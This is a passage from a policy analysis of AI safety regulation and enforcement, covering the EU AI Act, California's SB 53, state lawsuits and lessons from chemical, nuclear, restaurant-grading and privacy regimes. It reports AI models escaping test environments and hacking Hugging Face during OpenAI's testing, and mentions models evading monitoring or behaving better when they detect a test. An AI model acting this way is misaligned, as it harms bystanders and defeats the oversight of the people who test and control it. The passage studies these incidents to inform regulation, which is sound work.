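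In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had therefore made no finding against either company and imposed no fine. The requests may have made both companies more careful, but there is no public evidence either way.

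The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market and exempts research and testing before release, so lawyers have questioned whether it applies to models that escaped during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested an alternative argument, that the escapes might show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

If the exemption does apply, the law takes effect only at the point of sale, so it cannot help bystanders harmed before then, as Hugging Face was by the attack during OpenAI's testing. These are also the cases where consumer choice is weakest.

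SB 53 covers internal use in principle, but it might not have required a report of this incident either. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody would have to qualify another way, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Allegations, settlements and rulings

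California does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under SB 53 by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in February from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's published framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. No court has ruled on the dispute, which shows how a vague promise can remain hard to enforce even when it is legally binding.

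American states have been more active under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has yet to answer most of the allegations in court.

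In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which ended the case without a ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The agency claimed that the company's software had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The case began when a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview, but most harms from AI are harder for an outsider to demonstrate.

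Rulings against companies over their AI systems are rarer, and the clearest ones involve small sums. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer could prove his case because he had a screenshot.

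| Case | Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and OpenAI, Anthropic | AI Act | Information requests; no finding or fine |
| Midas Project and OpenAI | SB 53 | Allegation by a private group; no known state action |
| Nine American states and OpenAI | Existing state law | Lawsuits; no judgment |
| US employment agency and iTutorGroup | Age-discrimination law | Settlement, 2023 |
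| Customer and Air Canada | Negligence law | Ruling for the customer, 2024 |
| Italy's privacy authority and OpenAI | Privacy law | Order, 2023; fine, 2024, which OpenAI challenged |

In this small sample, the cases that ended in a payment or an order all used laws older than the AI system involved. This is partly because the laws for frontier models have been enforceable for less than a year, and partly because the cases raised questions that courts already know how to decide, such as whether a company misled a customer or discriminated by age. Courts have no experience in deciding whether a company tested a model enough for signs that it might escape.

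### What regulators can find out

A regulator can learn about a hidden danger in three main ways: the company reports it, someone else reports it, or its own officials find it.

Company reports are the easiest source to obtain, but the company initially decides whether an event counts as an incident. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to 高. Deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days have no effect if the company believes it has nothing to report. The public will also know little about how California's reporting duty works until 2027, when the state is due to publish its first anonymised summary of the reports.

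The AI Office has opened channels for anyone to file a complaint, for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its maker, and for people who work with an AI provider to report violations confidentially. Employees are probably the most valuable source, because they can know about a skipped test that left no trace outside the company. New York's experience suggests that officials also need to check whether complaints arrive and whether someone acts on them.

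The Act gives the Commission broad inspection powers but few staff to use them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require access to it and order the company to reduce a risk. The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect. By comparison, METR has placed six people inside Anthropic to assess that company's risks. With six people per company, the EU's unit could cover six companies if its staff did no other work.

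The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Act lets it hire independent experts to evaluate models, and a panel of scientists can alert it to dangers. It could also inspect a few companies closely at a time, since developers that don't know when they will be inspected have a reason to keep their records in order.

Staff numbers matter less if companies' reports are reliable, but officials often cannot check them. Uuk reports that in November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The group asked the EU to develop the ability to verify such claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests.

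Hiring outside auditors, as Illinois will require, moves the work away from the regulator but doesn't settle what a good audit is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that New York's rules left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the model or its training data. Frontier developers own their models and can give auditors direct access, but they choose what to show unless the law specifies what an auditor may demand.

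## Evidence from other industries

Laws written for frontier AI have been enforceable for less than a year, and most leading developers have made similar pledges, so researchers have little to compare. Older industries have decades of records on how companies behaved and whom they harmed. Some also have natural comparison groups, such as chemical companies that adopted a safety code and competitors that did not.

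### A code of conduct without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

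The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing waste, for example, but could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for falling short in the programme's first decade.

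In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

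Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. In one firm-level estimate, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only 1.7. When King and Lenox compared firms with others in the same line of business, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of four models. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

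Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found a similar result for pollution in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that firms chose whether to join. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

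The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants each year, or 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Self-interest could explain the contrast. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and injure its workers, while the neighbours breathe much of the pollution. A code that spreads good practice can help firms take measures that are already profitable, but it gives them little reason to spend money protecting other people. By this reasoning, AI companies are more likely to keep promises to prevent the theft of their models than promises to prevent fraud against people who don't use those models.

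The chemical industry answered its critics by changing the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry reply that cited a modernised management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certification. King considers impartial checks a necessary part of effective self-regulation, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

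However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

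One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company follows its management procedures even if its emissions aren't falling. AI audits could have the same weakness. If a frontier safety framework requires ten tests, an auditor can verify that the developer ran all ten, but this doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

American nuclear operators also regulated themselves after a disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sent experienced plant operators to inspect every nuclear plant in the country. *Hostages of each other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over one hundred interviews to describe how safety practices, appalling before the accident, improved afterwards.

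The operators had a financial reason to care about each other's mistakes. The nuclear blogger Devanney explains that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, in effect made them one another's insurers. If 50 operators had to split a $5 billion bill for an accident at one plant, each would owe $100 million, however carefully it ran its own reactors. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would have found it almost impossible to get insurance, so membership was voluntary only in theory.

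INPO could also call on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown after an inspection.

It also helped that there were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost little by helping another run its plant safely. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its contact with workers, managers and senior executives.

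The evidence for INPO is still weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. INPO covered every American plant, so Rees had no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the beginnings of nuclear safety culture to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. Interviews can show how INPO's inspections worked, but not how much safer the plants became than stricter regulation alone would have made them.

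### Grades in restaurant windows

Diners can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, much as chatbot users can't see a company's safety tests. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, a county ordinance required restaurants to display a card showing the result of their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the requirement, and until then their restaurants could choose whether to display the card.

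In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspection records and confidential tax data to study the effect of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Under mandatory display, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, while a B raised it by 0.7% and a C lowered it by about 1%. Average inspection scores rose by 5.3% where display was mandatory and 3.9% where it was voluntary.

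Higher scores might mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food. They estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by 20% compared with the rest of California. Cities including New York and Seattle later adopted grades, and officials and commentators often cited this result.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the result and then challenged it. In the years before the cards appeared, Southern California had one of the state's largest recorded salmonella outbreaks, apparently caused by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness was already falling across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County,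 which did not grade restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the Southern California counties outside Los Angeles. The model showed the same apparent benefit from grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy in that period. When they compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours and corrected the model, the effect disappeared.

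In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that there was a decline relative to central and northern California, but accept that it is not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. The outbreak seems the more likely explanation.

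Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so their challenge does not affect those findings. But the fall in illness was the main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without it, lenient grading is harder to rule out. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable.

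Diners responded to a simple, visible grade, but it is uncertain whether their choices made anyone healthier. AI developers could face a similar problem if a public safety grade led them to train models to score well on the test. Sales and scores might both rise while the models behaved no better in ordinary use.

### Security labels for connected devices

Internet-connected cameras, speakers and thermostats are closer to AI products, because a buyer may never discover that a device is insecure. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (2020), Johnson, Blythe and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices between devices that differed in price, features and security labels. People were more likely to choose a labelled device than an unlabelled one, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for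 premium features.

*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 180 people that was designed to reward honest choices. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) gives the example of choosing between $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates and $35 off one with no updates, where choosing the first meant giving up $20 for the updates. Participants paid up to 50% more for devices with reassuring labels than for devices with none. They placed the most value on having their data stored without their identity, and the least on a more secure but less convenient login.

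These results strengthen the case for AI safety labels where the user is at risk. They are weaker evidence for labels meant to protect other people, since most of the features protected the buyer's own data and device. Hackers use insecure cameras to attack other people's websites, but the experiments did not measure what buyers would pay to prevent that. A label also needs a trustworthy issuer. Emami-Naeini recommends a mandatory label, according to Duke Today, because companies could easily game a voluntary one.

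### What the GDPR changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Italy's data protection authority used against OpenAI, took effect in May 2018. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to measure the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). European firms cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. This comparison makes it less likely that a worldwide change in technology caused the difference. Storing less data reduces what a thief can steal, but the study did not measure whether people suffered fewer privacy harms.

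Some smaller firms lost business because of the law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the vendors that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Just after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. This fits the economic argument that a rule changes conduct only where companies expect enforcement.

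The effect on new products may have been larger. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They attribute the loss of about a third of the apps to GDPR, and found that launches of new apps fell by half. In their model, users eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. The law affected the whole store at once, so the study has no clean comparison group, and other changes in 2018 may explain part of the fall.

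The closest AI parallel is the EU's rules for high-risk uses, since the American frontier laws largely spare small developers.

### Which conditions AI meets

The table compares the four real-world cases on five conditions that affect whether their results apply to AI.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Hygiene grades | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible quality | Emissions only | To inspectors | Yes, through the grade | Partly |
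| Frequent small harms | Pollution, but not disasters | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Few firms | No | Yes | No | No |
| Credible regulator | Not behind the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, but uneven |
| Stable technology | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI model's hidden behaviour is harder to grade than a kitchen's cleanliness. Los Angeles inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants could not clean up specially for them. A model that detects a test may behave better during it, just as a restaurant might clean up before an inspection it expected. A useful AI grade would therefore need evidence from real use as well as laboratory tests.

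Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few firms, but they compete much harder. A nuclear operator could explain a safety improvement to another without losing customers. An AI company that shares the details of a safety problem may reveal how it builds its models, which is why Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's published assessment. King and Lenox note that American competition law can also limit the penalties an industry association imposes on its members. A joint AI pledge with serious penalties might need legal protection.

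AI companies also don't share liability the way nuclear operators do. If one developer's model causes a disaster, its rivals may suffer from public anger or new laws, but they don't automatically have to pay part of the damages. A law requiring them to share the damages would give each company a reason to inspect the others. But it would also penalise careful companies for a rival's mistakes, and might lead companies to conceal problems together.

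In the US nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected plants and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acted on its findings. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest equivalent to INPO's inspections, but METR has no regulator that will act on its findings in the same way. The European Commission could take the NRC's role, but the United States has no federal AI regulator with comparable powers.

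Rapid change is a problem for all three mechanisms. An INPO inspector could return to the same reactor for decades, but an AI company may replace a model within months. A label would have to identify the exact version tested and expire when the company changed it. Broad legal duties can last longer. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, yet Italy could apply it to ChatGPT in 2023 because the law covers personal data rather than a particular technology.

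### Rare and catastrophic harm

These cases are least useful for judging how to prevent an AI catastrophe, which would be far rarer than a salmonella outbreak. Even food poisoning was hard to study, because a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions. Ho and colleagues found that better statistical designs could not reliably detect even substantial effects of grading.

If a safety law halved the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore likely with or without the law, and would be very weak evidence that it worked. The same is true of a voluntary pledge, whose supporters could point to ten safe years even if it had achieved nothing.

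Most of these reforms also followed a visible failure. The Los Angeles ordinance came two months after the television report, INPO less than a year after Three Mile Island, and Responsible Care about five years after Bhopal. The nuclear industry survived its accident and could learn from it. If the AI industry waits for a comparable warning, it may not get one before a much larger disaster, and consumers could not undo the harm by switching products.

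Liability has limits here too. The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's total liability, so operators would not have to pay for all the damage from a sufficiently large accident. No insurance scheme could compensate people for an AI disaster that destroyed the companies and institutions responsible for paying.

Near misses offer more evidence than catastrophes because they happen more often. Regulators could compare how often different developers' models escape a test environment or evade monitoring, and check whether a new safeguard reduces the rate. But developers would have to report these incidents consistently. A law required both members and non-members of Responsible Care to report their emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that the program had failed. If reporting is voluntary, AI companies that report near misses could look more dangerous than those that don't.

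## Cases where the mechanisms are combined

American nuclear operators took their industry's own inspectors seriously partly because a government regulator could shut down a plant. Most voluntary AI commitments have no similar government backing, but a few laws now provide some.

### A framework the company has to follow

The California Legislature found in *SB 53* (2025) that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. Developers still choose their own thresholds and decide how much outside assessment is enough.

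Suppose the maker of the AI agent in the earlier example writes in its framework that every agent will have the $3 monitor, to reduce the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Before SB 53, the company could have left the monitor out and risked little more than bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, without showing that anyone was harmed. The law also bans materially false statements about compliance, so the company can't claim to have installed a monitor that it left out.

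However, SB 53 holds a company to a promise only until the company withdraws it, and the company can change the framework without anyone's approval. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could drop the monitor on 1 June and tell the public at the end of the month.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. OpenAI said it had used the safety report released with the model to try to clarify ambiguous wording in its framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". If the safety report materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish a revised version and its reasons for the change. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group made the accusation,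 said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The EU's optional code

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

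The code gets its legal effect from the AI Act. For example, the Act requires these few developers to reduce systemic risks, and the code describes practical ways to do so. The European Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

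A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

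Signatories can withdraw at any time, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they follow the code. Mistral signed the code, yet in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may have given the Commission documents that the public hasn't seen.

### False claims about safety

A company that has made no voluntary commitments can still break the law by misleading its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission has used general consumer-protection law against unsupported claims about AI products, including those of DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites this case as evidence that regulators don't need AI-specific laws to act.

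Suppose a chatbot maker advertises that outside experts test every model, then skips the tests for its latest one. Even if no law required the tests, a state attorney general can argue that subscribers paid for something they didn't get. The risk of such a claim gives the company a reason to keep its promise, and customers more reason to believe it when they compare products.

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama subpoenaed the company under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The subpoena requests, among other things, the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a safety concern about any model testing,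 according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Such a list could reveal warnings that managers ignored, but employees who expect to appear on one may stop putting their concerns in writing.

California also has a binding agreement with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta is investigating the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

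Laws against deception protect a company's customers better than they protect others. OpenAI's models would have harmed Hugging Face regardless of what OpenAI had told its subscribers. An attorney general also has little to disprove when a company makes only vague claims about safety.

### What disclosure could do for buyers

A law that makes companies publish safety information could help consumers choose. SB 53, for example, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A consumer magazine could use these summaries to compare models, and an app store could display the comparison next to the price.

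The summaries would often be of little use to someone choosing a chatbot. They don't have to cover flattery, privacy or invented facts, and the catastrophic risks they do cover mostly threaten people other than the user. Each company reports results from its own tests, so they are hard to compare. Some of the most revealing information stays private, including developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's reports on serious incidents will be anonymous, so a buyer who learns that six incidents happened in a year won't know which company to avoid.

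So far, specialists seem to be the main readers of these disclosures. Johnston's group checked OpenAI's conduct against its published framework, and the press reported the result. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades, which draw partly on published frameworks, are the closest thing to a guide for users. But no major app store or chatbot comparison site appears to use the reports that SB 53 requires, so there is little sign yet that the law has informed ordinary buyers.

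### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for regulation. The government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The government could withdraw a regulator's licence if that regulator's clients missed the target.

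Suppose the target is no more than one break-in per million agent tasks. One private regulator requires the $3 monitor, while another has found a method that works equally well for $1. Companies will hire the second, and strangers will be just as well protected. The government has to count break-ins but doesn't need to know how to build a monitor.

The main objection is that companies will prefer whichever regulator is least strict. The threat of losing a licence prevents this only if the government can measure the outcome. The government may be able to count break-ins, but a lax regulator could go decades without a catastrophe and so look as good as a strict one.

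### Independent verification

Another proposal lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, presents SB 53 as an example. The reasoning is that companies have much of the technical knowledge, while legislators need better evidence before they write stricter rules. The report recommends strengthening California's system for evaluating models and making sure the government hears about serious incidents.

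Finding independent people to do this work may be difficult. Among the report's contributors and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives incident reports. An early version of SB 53 required annual outside audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law doesn't require them.

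Within eight days of each other in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for outside evaluation of AI models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a release, a power that OpenAI's proposal did not give its evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that most of what OpenAI's system needed, including institutions to assess models, did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

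It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. If the developer does, an evaluator that asks for six more weeks of testing may lose next year's contract to one that would have approved the model at once, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. A government could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

### Liability backed by insurance

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay in advance for the harm they might do to strangers. An insurer that had to pay for break-ins could charge more for an agent without a monitor and inspect the company before covering it.

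In the earlier example, a company with $12 billion in assets left out the monitor because it could not pay for a $60 billion disaster. It expected to pay $1.20 per user in damages, and the monitor would save it money only if that figure exceeded $2. Suppose the law requires the company to buy $8 billion of insurance on top of its assets. If the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims, the premium adds 80 cents per user and the company breaks even on the monitor. With any more cover, installing the monitor saves it money, so the insurance can change the company's decision without covering the whole disaster.

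Insurers must be able to estimate the risk, and they have long records of car crashes but none of AI catastrophes. An insurer that can't tell how much the monitor reduces the risk will charge the same premium with or without it, which removes the incentive to use it. Insurance looks more promising for frequent harms such as deleted files, because insurers would soon learn from claims which products are dangerous.

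### Standards as a second-best

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for relying on private standards, which are common specifications that companies, researchers and civil society groups agree on through an open process. They call this a "second-best" solution. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Public consultation takes time, for instance, and the people with the most technical knowledge often have interests of their own. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with regulation as it exists, and conclude that standards adapt faster, use more expertise and cross borders more easily.

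They accept that standards aren't binding and that industry may capture the process of setting them. The first is a serious weakness when AI harms people who aren't the companies' customers, since companies adopt standards mainly in response to the market. The EU's experience also casts doubt on the claim about speed, because late technical standards were one reason it postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

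Laws can give standards some force without spelling out the technical details. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. BBB National Programs points out that courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards when judging whether a company behaved reasonably. Mueller and Yoo mostly compare standards with traditional regulation, so they leave open whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

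### Whether promises delay laws or prepare them

Some laws built on voluntary frameworks. California's legislators cited the frameworks as existing practice, and New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported all three laws, and then in June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that transparency was no longer enough and called for mandatory testing.

In August, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the attack. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He called the narrower approach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

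VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. The companies may still disagree on the details. Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

Evidence also suggests that companies used their influence to weaken the laws. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied against parts of SB 53 before legislators weakened it. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure. The final law largely requires what leading companies were already doing. A voluntary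 practice can therefore make a law easier to pass while limiting what it requires.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements instead of a law. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary process for the government to examine developers' powerful models shortly before release. BBB National Programs objects that such reviews don't amount to accountability, which also requires standards and independent evaluation. It runs self-regulation programmes, so it has an interest in the alternative it recommends. Federal officials have also considered overriding state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed one such effort by the Federal Communications Commission, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

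Voluntary frameworks seem to have prepared the way for transparency laws, but there is much less evidence that they have led to laws that let a government stop a release. The order of events can't show what legislators would have done without the frameworks. They might have passed nothing, or passed a stricter law sooner.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring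 more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why safety advocates objected to the draft bill. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

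Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Clark and Hadfield's proposal has the same problem, but it at least lets the government withdraw a bad regulator's licence.

Anthropic's draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as would the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July. Unlike that bill, the draft would prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so any strengthening would need another act of Congress. Hashim did prefer the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

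Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that its risk threshold came from California law. He said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that the government never could. He also promised to revise the draft so that states would keep a larger role. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

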